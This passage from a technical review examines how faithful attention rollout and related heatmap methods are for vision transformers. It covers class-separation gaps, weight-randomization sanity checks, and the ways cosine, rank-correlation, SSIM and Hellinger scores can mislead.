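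F is the score of the map for the class whose logit was recorded, and F′ is the score of the map for the other class. The gap F − F′ measures class separation. In the four-patch example, a "cat" map that ranks the patches in the opposite order has an F′ of −4, so the gap is 8. A class-agnostic method has a gap of zero.

In the table below, the areas are in the test's own units, and F′ is F minus the published gap. The last column gives F for 1,000 images drawn at random from ImageNet. Smooth CDAM averages 50 CDAM maps computed with small random changes to the tokens. Gradient-weighted rollout appears in the paper as "relevance propagation".

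| Method | F, right class | F′, wrong class | Gap | F, random images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention map | 393 | 393 | 0 | 771 |
| Partial LRP | 348 | 345 | 3 | 674 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 643 | 350 | 293 | 957 |
| Grad-CAM | 643 | −38 | 681 | 733 |
| CDAM | 632 | −107 | 739 | 623 |
| Smooth CDAM | 827 | 4 | 823 | 890 |

Partial LRP's gap of 3 confirms, on images that test the question, what Chefer and colleagues' table suggested. The result for gradient-weighted rollout is more surprising, because its map for the wrong class scores 54% as high as its map for the right class. Adding gradients to rollout therefore separates the classes only partly. This is consistent with attention weights shared by all classes dominating the product, although the experiment does not isolate the cause.

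The last column shows that ordinary images are a poor test of class separation. On the random images, the raw attention map outscores CDAM by 771 to 623, and gradient-weighted rollout outscores every other method. On images with several objects, CDAM outscores the attention map by 632 to 393. Su and Luo found that rollout fell behind in the same way when they used a different model and a different method of removing patches.

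A larger gap is not always better. CDAM's negative F′ means that its map for one class tends to rank the evidence for the other class in reverse order. This is correct when each object is evidence against the other class, but wrong when the model bases both logits on the same patches. The gap also depends on how good the maps are. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, had a gap of −11, but its F was only −4. Its maps may change a lot with the class without being informative about either class.

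Brocki and colleagues checked their results with a second test that blurs randomly placed squares. It measures the correlation between the total heatmap score inside a square and the resulting change in the logit. The gap in this measure was 14.6 for CDAM, 6.6 for gradient-weighted rollout and 0.0 for partial LRP. The attention map's two maps are identical, so its gap of −0.2 must be noise, perhaps from the random placement of the squares.

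*Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022) proposes ViT Shapley, which trains a second network to estimate each patch's average contribution to the output. The paper measures faithfulness as the correlation between patches' heatmap scores and the effect of removing those patches, both for the image's own class and for the other classes. In one comparison, ViT Shapley scored 0.801 for the image's own class and 0.747 for the others. Grad-CAM scored 0.770 and −0.740, so its maps for the other classes were nearly reversed. This would happen if those maps still highlighted the main object, because removing it makes the other classes more probable.

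The paper gives rollout a score of 0.787 for the image's own class and leaves its entry for the others blank. For a perturbation test on probabilities, the missing result follows from arithmetic. If the image's own class has probability p and there are C classes, the others have an average probability of

$$\frac{1-p}{C-1},$$

which rises whenever p falls. A class-agnostic map that scores F for the image's own class therefore has an average score of −F/(C − 1) for the others.

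Grad-CAM's results vary between these studies partly because the name covers several methods. Grad-CAM was designed for a network's last convolutional layer, which a standard vision transformer lacks, so each group must choose a substitute. Chefer and colleagues used the [CLS] token's attention weights in the last layer, while Brocki and colleagues used the outputs of the last attention layer. Eriksson and colleagues tried the outputs of late attention layers and found that most of the maps looked like nonsense.

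### Whether contrastive maps separate similar classes better

Eriksson and colleagues' numbers for contrastive maps come from their convolutional bird classifier, not from the vision transformer. Their test keeps the parts of an image that a map marks as positive for a class and blurs the rest. It then compares the two most probable classes through the relative probability

$$\frac{e^{y_1}}{e^{y_1}+e^{y_2}},$$

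where y₁ is the logit of the class in question and y₂ that of its rival.

On images where the second most probable species had a probability above 0.1, its relative probability averaged 0.288. Keeping the parts that an ordinary Grad-CAM map marked as positive for this species raised this to 0.461, so the other species was still more probable on average. Keeping the parts marked by the contrastive map raised it to 0.759. For the most probable species, the relative probability rose from 0.712 to 0.747 with the ordinary map and to 0.858 with the contrastive one.

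When the second species had a probability below 0.1, the contrastive map lost its advantage for the leading species (0.981 with the ordinary map and 0.979 with the contrastive one). Contrastive maps therefore seem useful mainly when another class is also fairly probable. Eriksson and colleagues add that the improvement is unsurprising, because the contrastive method uses the gradient of the same kind of probability that the test measures. The improvement is still useful evidence that an ordinary class-specific map can mark features shared by two similar classes and miss those that distinguish them.

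### Comparing two maps directly

A simpler measure skips perturbation and compares the two maps themselves. If m_i and n_i are the scores of patch i in the maps for two classes, with averages m̄ and n̄, their correlation is

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)(n_i-\bar n)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (n_i-\bar n)^2}} .$$

Plain rollout has a correlation of exactly 1 on every image. Correlation ignores differences in overall scale, which is appropriate because software usually rescales each map for display. However, one dominant patch can push the correlation close to 1. The maps (6, 2, 1, 1) and (6, 1, 2, 1) rank the two middle patches in opposite order, but their correlation is 0.94. Their rank correlation, which uses only the order of the scores, is 0.5. Reporting both helps distinguish maps that are nearly identical from maps that share one bright spot.

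Distances between maps are harder to interpret. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) computed the straight-line (l₂) distance between maps for two classes on 10,000 ImageNet images. With a convolutional network, the average distance was much larger for plain gradients than for two methods that modify the gradient during backpropagation. But *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021) found a method whose distances were misleading. Its two maps were almost identical on some images. On others, one class had a negative logit and its map was entirely zero, which made the distance large even though a blank map doesn't show where the evidence for that class lies.

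There is no agreed threshold for similarity. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) treats maps as similar when their structural similarity index (SSIM) exceeds 0.99, a threshold based on how people perceive image similarity. It proposed this threshold for weight randomization, but one could also use it to compare maps for two classes. The methods in *When Explanations Lie* that scored very close to 1 would fail, but the threshold is lenient, since a method with an SSIM of 0.98 would pass.

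*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) proves that uncorrelated maps minimize the expected magnitude of the SSIM, so random noise gets the best possible result. A similarity score therefore needs a second measure of whether the maps differ in the right places.

*FunnyBirds* (2023) provides such a measure with computer-generated birds. Each of its 50 classes is a unique combination of a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail. For each test image, the procedure picks two other classes that each share two parts with the bird, with no part in common between the pairs. Let P₁ and P₂ be these pairs of parts, and let m₁(P) and m₂(P) be the total scores that the maps for the two classes give to the parts in P. The target sensitivity for one image is

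$$\tfrac12\Big(\big[m_1(P_1)>m_2(P_1)\big]+\big[m_2(P_2)>m_1(P_2)\big]\Big),$$

where each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is not. The final score is the average over all images. The test uses only images where removing P₁ lowers the first class's output more than removing P₂ does, and the reverse for the second class. This ensures that the model's evidence for the two classes really differs, which a comparison of maps alone cannot establish.

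*FunnyBirds* treats target sensitivity as impossible to compute for rollout, because rollout has no target class. If one enters the same map twice anyway, neither inequality holds and the score is 0. Two unrelated random maps would score about 0.5, so a method has to score well above 0.5 to pass. The measures fail in different ways:

| Measure | Same map for both classes | Unrelated random maps |
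|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1 | about 0 |
| SSIM | 1 | low |
| Gap F − F′ | 0 | about 0 |
| Target sensitivity | 0 | about 0.5 |

On images where the evidence for the two classes differs, a method fails if the correlation or SSIM between the two classes' heatmaps is near 1. It also fails if the similarity is low but the gap is near zero, because the maps then change with the class but do not follow the evidence.

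## How the weight randomization test works and what it must show for rollout

The randomization test replaces the model's trained weights with random ones instead of changing the target class. For plain rollout, the formula determines part of the outcome, and much of the rest depends on how the tester draws the random weights.

### The procedure

Adebayo and colleagues randomized trained classifiers in two ways. In cascading randomization, they started at the output layer and replaced the trained weights with random ones one layer at a time, recomputing the heatmap after each step, until no trained weights were left. For Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, this took 17 steps, each randomizing one block's filters, biases and normalization parameters.

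The layer-by-layer test randomizes each layer in turn, while all the others keep their trained weights, to find out which layers a heatmap depends on.

A separate test randomizes the training data. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained the same architecture until it reproduced more than 95% of them. A network can do this only by memorizing, so on new images it does no better than guessing. They then compared its heatmaps for test images with those of a model trained on the true labels. If the two sets are alike, the heatmap method cannot explain how images relate to their labels.

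### The similarity scores

Adebayo and colleagues used four scores to compare maps. Two are versions of Spearman's rank correlation, one using the raw map values and the other their absolute values, so that strong evidence for or against a class ranks equally high. For example, the maps (4, −3, 2, −1) and (4, 3, −2, −1) have a rank correlation of 1 with absolute values but only 0.2 without them.

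The third score is the structural similarity index. For two small windows a and b at the same place in the two maps, it is

$$\text{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+c_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)} ,$$

where μ is the mean, σ² the variance and σ_ab the covariance of the windows, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The score for the whole map is the average over all windows, which were 5 pixels wide in this study.

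The fourth score compares the edges in the two maps. It divides each map into 16 × 16 pixel cells, builds a histogram of edge strength by direction for each cell, and computes the Pearson correlation between the two maps' histograms.

To find out what counts as a low score, Adebayo and colleagues compared the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images with random noise. Each of the four scores averaged within 0.002 of zero.

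Rollout has no negative entries, so its two rank correlations are always equal. This matters because the difference between them revealed the problem with some methods in the 2018 study.

### Which methods failed on convolutional networks

Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed the test. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient of a logit with respect to the pixels but sets negative values to zero at each activation unit on the way back. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by a Grad-CAM map. Neither method's maps changed noticeably on any architecture or dataset, however many layers were random. For example, guided backpropagation gave virtually indistinguishable maps for a network trained to estimate a child's age from a hand X-ray and for one with entirely random weights.

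Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. However, Grad-CAM's structural similarity on Inception v3 stayed high, close to that of the two methods that failed, so whether it passes depends on the score used.

Two other methods, gradient times input and integrated gradients, gave mixed results. The first multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, and the second averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. A bird remained visible in their maps after several blocks were randomized, and the rank correlation stayed high when computed on absolute values. Without absolute values, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The maps kept the outline of the bird but lost the information about which pixels counted for or against the class.

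Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, explain that the outline survives randomization because multiplying an image by two different sets of random numbers gives two pictures that both look like the image. To fix this, they compute a map for every class and keep a pixel only if its score for the target class is the highest positive or lowest negative score across all classes. In a random network with k classes, each class is equally likely to have that score, so a pixel goes blank with probability about 1 − 1/k. When they randomized any layer of a convolutional network, the map became almost blank.

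With shuffled labels, gradients and Grad-CAM again changed substantially. Guided backpropagation changed visibly too, but its maps still highlighted most of the handwritten digit, so a viewer could easily have accepted them as explanations.

### Which weights rollout depends on

Each layer of a vision transformer applies LayerNorm to the tokens before attention and again before the feed-forward network. LayerNorm shifts and scales each token vector so that its entries have a mean of zero and a variance of one, then multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. The model applies LayerNorm once more after the last layer.

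A layer's attention matrix depends on its query and key projections, the LayerNorm before them, and the tokens it receives from the layer below. Those tokens depend on every weight in the lower layers and on how the model turned the image into tokens. These dependencies determine how many of the 12 matrices in the rollout product can change when a tester randomizes part of the model.

| Weights randomized | Matrices that can change |
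|---|---|
| Classifier head and final LayerNorm | 0 |
| Last layer's value and output projections, feed-forward network and second LayerNorm | 0 |
| Last layer's query or key projection, or first LayerNorm | 1 |
| All weights in the top k layers | k |
| All weights in layer ℓ alone, counted from the input | 13 − ℓ |
| Patch projection, position embeddings or starting [CLS] vector | 12 |

Randomizing the weights in the first two rows reduces the model's predictions to guesses but leaves the rollout map exactly the same, with a similarity of 1 on every score. In a base-sized model with 1,000 classes, these weights make up about 6.7 million of 86.6 million, or 8%. This result makes it hard to accept Jia and colleagues' description of the quantity rollout computes as "a first-order property of the decision itself".

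If a method's maps never change with the classifier head, the method must also be class-agnostic. Swapping the "dog" and "cat" weights in the head swaps the two logits and therefore the two maps, so the maps can only stay unchanged if they were already identical. A class-agnostic method can still depend on the head, however. For example, the gradient of the sum of all logits depends on the head but is the same for every target class.

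In the shuffled-label test, rollout likewise cannot change if the transformer is frozen and only its classifier head learns the labels. If the whole transformer learns them, its attention weights change, and the test's result is not known in advance.

Randomizing one layer at a time does not isolate that layer's effect on rollout. Randomizing the first layer can change all 12 attention matrices, because the trained layers above it receive tokens unlike those in training. Cascading randomization from the top layer down is easier to interpret, since the attention matrices below the randomized layers do not change.

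### Randomizing the last layer

Write R′ for the product of the 11 lower matrices, so that the full rollout is R = (½A_L + ½I)R′. If a_j is the [CLS] token's attention to token j in the last layer, the [CLS] row of R is

$$R_{\text{CLS}}=\tfrac12 R'_{\text{CLS}}+\tfrac12\sum_{j} a_j R'_{j} .$$

The first term does not depend on the last layer, so half of the row stays the same whatever random weights the tester draws. If the new attention is uniform, with every a_j equal to 1/n for n tokens, the second term becomes half the average of all the rows of R′.

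In the two-layer example from the first section, rollout's [CLS] row for the trained model was (0.38, 0.205, 0.415), with the [CLS] token's own share first. Making the second layer's attention uniform changes the row to (0.417, 0.167, 0.417). Patch 2 still ranks above patch 1, and its score rises only from 0.415 to 0.417. By contrast, the last layer's raw attention to the two patches changes from (0.5, 0.3) to equal weights.

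If the top k layers all have uniform attention and R′ now stands for the product of the layers below them, the [CLS] row is

$$2^{-k}R'_{\text{CLS}}+\left(1-2^{-k}\right)\frac1n\sum_j R'_j .$$

By the sixth randomized layer, the [CLS] token's row contributes less than 2% of the rollout map. The rest shows how much the average token draws on each patch through the lower layers, which are still trained. If the [CLS] token and the average token draw on the same patches in the trained model, the rollout map can stay similar to the trained model's map through much of the cascade. This similarity would not show that rollout is independent of the weights, because half of the layers it uses would still be trained.

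### When all attention is uniform

Let J be the n × n matrix whose entries are all 1/n. If attention is uniform in every layer, each matrix in the rollout product is ½I + ½J. Multiplying J by itself gives J again, since each entry is a sum of n terms of 1/n². It follows that

$$\left(\tfrac12 I+\tfrac12 J\right)^2=\tfrac14 I+\tfrac34 J ,$$

and each further multiplication halves the share of the identity matrix. For L layers, the product is

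$$R=2^{-L}I+\left(1-2^{-L}\right)J .$$

The identity matrix affects only the [CLS] token's own entry, which the heatmap leaves out. Every patch therefore gets the same score, (1 − 2^{−L})/n. With 12 layers and 197 tokens, this is about 0.0051 for every image.

A trained model's map is not flat, so the rollout map must change in this case. Passing the test shows only that the trained model's attention was not uniform, which is little evidence that the map identifies the right patches.

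Both kinds of correlation are also undefined for a flat map because they divide by its spread, which is zero, so the tester has to choose a value. Structural similarity is defined, but for a flat window its second factor reduces to c₂/(σ_a² + c₂), which is near 0 where the trained map varies and 1 where the trained map is also flat.

In practice, attention from random weights is at best nearly uniform, and software can hide this by rescaling the map. *An Interpretable Vision Transformer Framework for Automated Brain Tumor Classification* (2026) describes a typical procedure of rescaling each rollout map to the range from 0 to 1 before laying it over the brain scan. If patch scores differ by 1%, rescaling stretches that difference to the full range of colours. Rank correlation has the same effect because it uses only the order of the scores. The test then compares the trained map with whatever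 slight pattern the random weights produced.

### How initialization decides the outcome

How close random attention is to uniform depends on the size of the random weights. The following arithmetic assumes a token width of 768, a head size of 64 and LayerNorm gains of 1, so each token entry has a variance of one. It also assumes the query and key weights are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

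Each entry of a query or key is a sum of 768 terms and has a variance of 768σ². The dot product of a query and a key adds up 64 products, each with a variance of (768σ²)². Its standard deviation is therefore √64 × 768σ², and dividing by √64, as the attention formula requires, leaves

$$\text{standard deviation of an attention score}=768\,\sigma^2 .$$

These are the scores before the softmax. The last column of the table shows how many times more attention a token gets when its score is one standard deviation above the average than when it is one below.

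| Initialization | σ | Standard deviation of scores | Ratio of attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, σ = 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.08 | 1.2 |
| Normal, σ = 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.31 | 1.8 |
| Xavier, σ² = 1/768 | 0.036 | 1.0 | 7.4 |
| Kaiming, σ² = 2/768 | 0.051 | 2.0 | 55 |

Xavier and Kaiming initialization are standard rules for scaling a layer's weights according to its width. Adebayo and colleagues used σ = 0.01 for a small convolutional network, but copying this value to a vision transformer would give nearly uniform attention. With σ = 0.02, a token's weight typically differs from the uniform value of 1/197 by about 31% in one head, and by about 9% after averaging over 12 independent heads. Uniform attention is therefore still a fair approximation at σ = 0.02, but not with Kaiming initialization.

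Several papers treat attention at initialization as uniform. Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022), in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, assume this to simplify their analysis and prove it for the limit in which the query and key vectors have infinitely many entries. Their simulations with about 512 entries came close to the theory. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) likewise argues that attention scores in language models approach zero in this limit under Kaiming or Xavier scaling.

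The limit does not determine the result for a vision transformer, because LayerNorm makes a token's squared length equal to its width. A wider model therefore has longer tokens, which cancels the effect of its smaller weights. Under the Kaiming rule used here, the standard deviation of the scores is 2 at any width and head size.

Similarity between tokens also reduces the spread of scores within a row. The part that the tokens share adds the same amount to every score in the row, and the softmax removes it. An average cosine similarity of ρ between tokens therefore multiplies the spread by √(1 − ρ). A similarity of 0.9 would reduce the Kaiming value from 2 to about 0.6.

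Noci and colleagues showed that tokens become more alike with depth in a transformer with random weights, even with residual connections. For 197 tokens that start out unrelated, their formulas give an average similarity of 0.24 after six layers and 0.95 after 12. The formulas assume uniform attention, no LayerNorm and no nonlinear steps in the feed-forward networks, so these values are only a rough guide to a real model. They suggest that attention in a random model can be uneven in the lower layers and much more uniform near the top.

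Uneven attention does not always produce an equally uneven rollout map, because each multiplication averages the rows of many tokens. This averaging evens out the map when different tokens attend to different patches, but keeps the uneven pattern when they attend to the same ones.

A the attention map from a model with random weights still partly follows the image. For a fixed query, a patch's score is a weighted sum of the entries in its token, so patches with similar tokens get similar scores even if the weights are random. The map can therefore give one level of attention to the sky and another to the grass. Where these regions match those in the trained model's map, the two maps will look alike even though the random model has learned nothing.

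Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Random Transformers as Adaptive Sequence Smoothers for Sleep Staging*, show that random attention can preserve useful structure. When they classified successive 30-second stretches of brain recordings by sleep stage, adding an untrained transformer after a pretrained encoder raised accuracy from 68.0% to 72.9%, while a trained one reached 77.3%. They attribute the gain to random attention averaging over the sequence while preserving differences between dissimilar stretches. Sleep stages change slowly, which favours such averaging, so the size of the gain is not evidence about images.

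### How gradient-weighted rollout differs

Gradient-weighted rollout can change as soon as the classifier head is randomized, because the gradients it uses depend on the head's weights. In the dog-and-cat example, the weights for "dog" were (1, −1), and the map for "dog" was (0.6, 0). If we replace those weights with random values of (0.3, 0.8), the products of attention and gradient are 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for the dog patch and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for the cat patch. The cat patch now ranks first, while plain rollout still gives (0.6, 0.4).

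The change can also be small. Random weights of (0.5, 0.4) give (0.30, 0.16), and the dog patch still ranks first because it has more attention. The shared attention weights can therefore make maps look alike before and after randomization, just as they make maps for different classes look alike.

Gradient-weighted rollout also depends on the last layer's value projection, output projection and feed-forward network, because the gradient passes through them. After the first step of a cascading test, plain rollout therefore has a similarity of exactly 1, while the similarity for gradient-weighted rollout may already have fallen. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports a similar early fall for another type of transformer map. Similarity dropped when the model's classification layer was randomized, and it dropped more steeply on rank correlation than on Pearson correlation.

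### What a tester has to report

The word "randomized" doesn't specify which weights the tester replaced. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) randomized the linear layers of the attention modules from the top down, which leaves the feed-forward networks trained. For rollout, the tester should list the query, key and value projections separately, because random queries or keys in the last layer can change the map, but random values there cannot.

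The report should list the treatment of LayerNorm separately. Resetting LayerNorm usually means setting all gains to 1 and all offsets to 0, as the arithmetic above assumes. If the tester keeps trained gains, and these are typically 0.5, both queries and keys shrink by half and the spread of scores falls to a quarter. If a program draws every parameter, including the gains, from a normal distribution with σ = 0.02, the scores shrink to almost nothing and the map becomes practically flat.

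Position embeddings, the learned vectors that encode each patch's place in the grid, can carry a trained pattern into an otherwise random model. If neighbouring patches have similar embeddings, they tend to get similar heat, and the map may show smooth blobs that a viewer could mistake for an object. The map also depends on the starting [CLS] vector. If that vector, its position embedding, the LayerNorm offsets and the query biases are all zero, the [CLS] token's query in the first layer is zero and its attention in that layer is exactly uniform.

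The report should give the initialization rule and the number of random seeds, because the map from one seed may happen to resemble the trained map more than the map from another. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomized ten randomly selected layers and used 32 images and a single seed, so its result can depend on which layers were selected as well as on the new weights. The paper also measured change as one minus the absolute correlation, so a perfectly reversed map counts as unchanged.

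The resolution of the compared maps also matters. Rollout produces only 196 separate patch scores, however large the displayed map. The rank correlation between two unrelated sets of 196 scores has a standard deviation of about 0.07, or more if neighbouring patches have similar scores, so a correlation of 0.1 on one image is weak evidence of similarity. If the maps are enlarged to 224 × 224 pixels, each 16 × 16 pixel cell in the edge-based score covers exactly one patch, and any edges inside it come from the enlargement.

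The tester should also state which heatmap formula they used. *Protego* (2025), a paper on detecting images altered to fool a classifier, gives a formula for gradient-weighted rollout that omits the step of setting negative products to zero. Without that step, the two rank correlations can differ, and a change of sign after randomization becomes visible.

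## Randomization results on vision transformers and disputes over the scores

The result of a randomization test depends on the similarity score as well as the random weights. Cosine similarity is a common choice, but for heatmaps without negative values it can stay close to 1 even when the ranking of the patches has changed completely.

### Why cosine similarity stays high

Let m be a map of n patch scores, none of them negative, and let v be their standard deviation divided by their mean m̄. The cosine similarity between this map and a completely flat one is

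$$\frac{\sum_i m_i}{\sqrt n\,\sqrt{\sum_i m_i^2}}=\frac{n\bar m}{\sqrt n\,\sqrt{n\,\bar m^2(1+v^2)}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+v^2}} .$$

A map with v = 0.3 therefore has a cosine of 0.96 with a map that contains no information at all. If the second map is not flat but has a relative spread of w, and the two maps have a Pearson correlation of r, the cosine is

$$\frac{1+r\,v\,w}{\sqrt{(1+v^2)(1+w^2)}} .$$

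With v = w = 0.3, two unrelated maps have a cosine of 0.92. Two exactly opposite maps still have a cosine of 0.83, as with (1.3, 0.7) and (0.7, 1.3), which rank their two patches in opposite order. Correlation avoids this problem because it subtracts the mean from each map first.

### Plain rollout on a small medical model

A test in *qZACH-ViT* (Angelakis, 2026) shows the effect clearly and includes plain rollout. The model is a vision transformer with two layers and about 250,000 weights, trained on small collections of medical images with 50 training images per class. It has no [CLS] token or position embeddings. It scores each patch for each class and averages these scores over the patches to get the logits. The normalized patch scores also serve as the model's own heatmap, which Angelakis calls intrinsic.

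Angelakis randomized all the weights and compared the maps before and after on 28 images, four from each of seven datasets. One score is the overlap between the top 10% of patches in the two maps, which is about 0.10 for unrelated rankings. Another is the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which treats each map as a probability distribution and is zero when the two are identical.

| Method | Cosine | Rank correlation | Top-10% overlap | JS divergence |
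|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 | 0.0210 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 | 0.0000 |
| Intrinsic map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 | 0.0102 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 | 0.0373 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 | 0.0890 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 | 0.0002 |

Gradient-weighted rollout did not change at all after randomization when measured by cosine similarity, but its ranking of the patches changed almost completely when measured by rank correlation and overlap. The intrinsic map shows the same contrast, with a cosine similarity of 0.963 and an overlap close to chance.

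The formula above accounts for the intrinsic map's cosine. If the randomized model's map is flat, a cosine of 0.963 means that the trained map has a relative spread of 0.28. The JS divergence gives a similar answer, since for two nearly flat maps it is approximately

$$\frac{v^2+w^2-2r\,v\,w}{8}$$

in natural logarithms. With v = 0.28 and w = 0, this is 0.0098, close to the reported 0.0102. For such maps, both scores mostly measure how far the maps are from flat, so the JS divergence does not provide an independent check on the cosine.

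For gradient-weighted rollout, a JS divergence that rounds to 0.0000 implies that patch scores typically differ from their average by no more than about 2%. The scores may be this uniform because the model has no [CLS] token. Angelakis averages the rollout matrix over all its rows, and averaging the rows of an identity matrix gives each of the n patches the same score, 1/n. If the method adds the identity matrix in each layer, as gradient-weighted rollout usually does, this constant can be much larger than the products of attention and gradient. In a model with a [CLS] token, the identity matrix contributes only to the [CLS] token's own entry, which the heatmap leaves out.

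Plain rollout does badly on the scores that depend on ranking, with the highest rank correlation and overlap of the six methods. An overlap of 0.259 means about five of the 20 highest-ranked patches stay in the top 20, compared with two by chance. Yet its cosine is the second lowest, so it would seem to be one of the methods most sensitive to the weights if judged by cosine alone.

Angelakis concludes that integrated gradients is the most clearly sensitive method on all four measures. The table does not support this, because integrated gradients has the second-highest overlap, at 0.225, and a rank correlation further from zero than Grad-CAM's.

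Rollout's remaining similarity probably comes from the images, since the test randomized all the weights and the model has no position embeddings, which could have carried a trained pattern. Without position embeddings, two patches with identical pixels have identical tokens in every layer and get the same score, whatever the weights. Many medical images have a large, plain background, so the background patches tend to move up or down the ranking together.

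This also makes the average rank correlation hard to interpret. Suppose an image consists of a uniform object on a uniform background, and the trained model's map ranks the object higher. The correlation is 1 if a random model's map also ranks the object higher, and −1 if it ranks the background higher. An average near zero over 28 images could come from strong correlations of both signs. Reporting the average absolute value of the correlations as well would show whether this happened.

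### A base-sized vision transformer

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) ran the test on a larger scale, with 565 ImageNet images and three networks, one of them a base-sized vision transformer. The final step of its cascade re-initialized every convolutional and linear layer with the Kaiming method, but LayerNorm, the position embeddings, the starting [CLS] vector and the query, key and value projections kept their trained values.

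The next table gives the similarity at that final step for selected methods, with the correlation between edge histograms in the last column. LIME and KernelSHAP divide the image into segments of similar colour and estimate each segment's effect on the output by hiding combinations of segments. The last row is a version of LRP that passes positive and negative contributions back separately, with weights of 2 and −1.

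| Method | Rank correlation | Edge correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | −0.003 | 0.041 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | −0.009 | 0.130 |
| "AR" (presumably plain rollout) | 0.120 | 0.153 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | −0.175 | 0.150 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.272 | 0.362 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.131 | 0.867 |
| LIME | 0.248 | 0.861 |
| LRP with separate signs | 0.454 | 0.469 |

If AR is plain rollout, its rank correlation of 0.120 is close to the 0.158 that Angelakis found with a very different model. Both values are low but positive, and gradient-weighted rollout has a lower correlation in both studies. The base-sized model's values are averages over images, so they do not show how much the result would vary with another draw of random weights.

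The weights that stayed trained matter a great deal for rollout because they include the query and key projections, which are used directly to compute attention. The "fully randomized" model therefore still computed attention with trained projections, applied to scrambled tokens. In the first layer, even the [CLS] token's query was the same as in the trained model, because its starting vector and position embedding, LayerNorm and the query projection had not changed. So the value of 0.120 does not show how rollout responds to random queries and keys.

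The reason is probably how PyTorch, the software library the model uses, stores attention weights. Its standard attention module keeps the query, key and value projections in one packed array rather than in a linear layer, so a program that re-initializes every linear layer will skip them. Anyone testing rollout this way should check that the query and key weights have changed.

The paper is also inconsistent about these projections. When it describes the procedure, it says they kept their trained weights, but when it later compares individual images, it says the test re-initialized them in the last layer.

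The retained weights may also have raised the similarity for LRP, which holds the attention weights fixed and passes scores back through the value projections. They cannot fully explain it, because the same LRP rule still gave a rank correlation of 0.299 on VGG-16, a convolutional network whose layers were all random by the final step.

The edge-based score can be misleading for LIME and KernelSHAP. Both methods compute their segments from the image alone, so the segment boundaries don't move after randomization. The edge correlation is therefore about 0.86 even though the segments' ranking has changed considerably. On ResNet-50, another convolutional network, the randomized model's output no longer depended on the segments, so both methods produced blank maps. The paper assigns blank maps a similarity of 0, which looks like the best possible result if one reads the table without its note.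 The same convention would give rollout a perfect result whenever random attention is exactly uniform.

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* and *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* used cascading randomization to test their own attention-based maps, so those results do not apply to plain attention rollout.

### Changes that the map does not show

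Two models can produce the same heatmap through different computations. To detect this, *Playing the Network Backward* describes methods such as gradients and LRP as random walks from the output back to the input. At each neuron, the walk either stops or moves to a neuron in the layer below, with probabilities that depend on the network's weights and, for LRP, on the activations. Each pixel's value in the heatmap is a signed, weighted sum over the paths that reach it.

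The paper compares two models by the probabilities Π_A and Π_B that they give to each complete path ζ, using the Hellinger distance

$$H=\sqrt{1-\sum_{\zeta}\sqrt{\Pi_A(\zeta)\,\Pi_B(\zeta)}} .$$

The Hellinger distance is 0 if each path has the same probability in both models and 1 if the models have no path in common. Suppose two paths lead to patch 1 and two others lead to patch 2. Model A uses one path to each patch and model B uses the other, each with a probability of 0.5. Their maps are both (0.5, 0.5), but the distance is 1.

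In the cascading test, the distance rose as soon as the first layer was randomized, then levelled off near the value for two independently randomized copies of the network, which was about 0.96 for the vision transformer. That value is below 1 because walks in both copies sometimes stop early at the same neurons. Counting only walks that reach the input raises it to 1.000. The LRP map kept its rank correlation of 0.454 even though the computation had changed almost completely, because adding up the paths hid part of the change.

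The two measures also ranked individual images differently. After the vision transformer's last layer was randomized, the images with the largest Hellinger distances were not the ones whose maps had changed most. The rank correlations between distance and map similarity were between −0.12 and 0.02.

However, a large distance does not show that the model behaves differently. For the LRP version, the average distance was 0.789 between two photographs of the same class passed through the same trained vision transformer, and 0.882 between photographs of different classes. The distance also depends on how the neurons are numbered. Renumbering the hidden neurons, together with their weights, leaves the model's outputs and heatmaps unchanged but changes the neuron numbers along the walks. The paper acknowledges that a map that keeps its structure under randomization remains inadequate for finding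 faults in a model, even if the computation behind it has changed.

The paper does not apply this distance to rollout, but one could. Each row of rollout's layer matrices sums to one, so rollout is also a random walk, from the [CLS] token down to the input tokens. If Â_ℓ and B̂_ℓ are the layer matrices of the two models, the sum in the Hellinger formula is the total of the [CLS] row of

$$S_L\,S_{L-1}\cdots S_1,\qquad (S_\ell)_{ij}=\sqrt{(\hat A_\ell)_{ij}\,(\hat B_\ell)_{ij}} .$$

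In the two-layer example from the first section, the path distributions before and after making the second layer's attention uniform are 0.073 apart. The [CLS] rows are only 0.038 apart, so about half of the change disappears when the paths are added up. Renumbering the neurons would not affect the distance between the path distributions, because rollout's paths run through tokens, which correspond to fixed places in the image.

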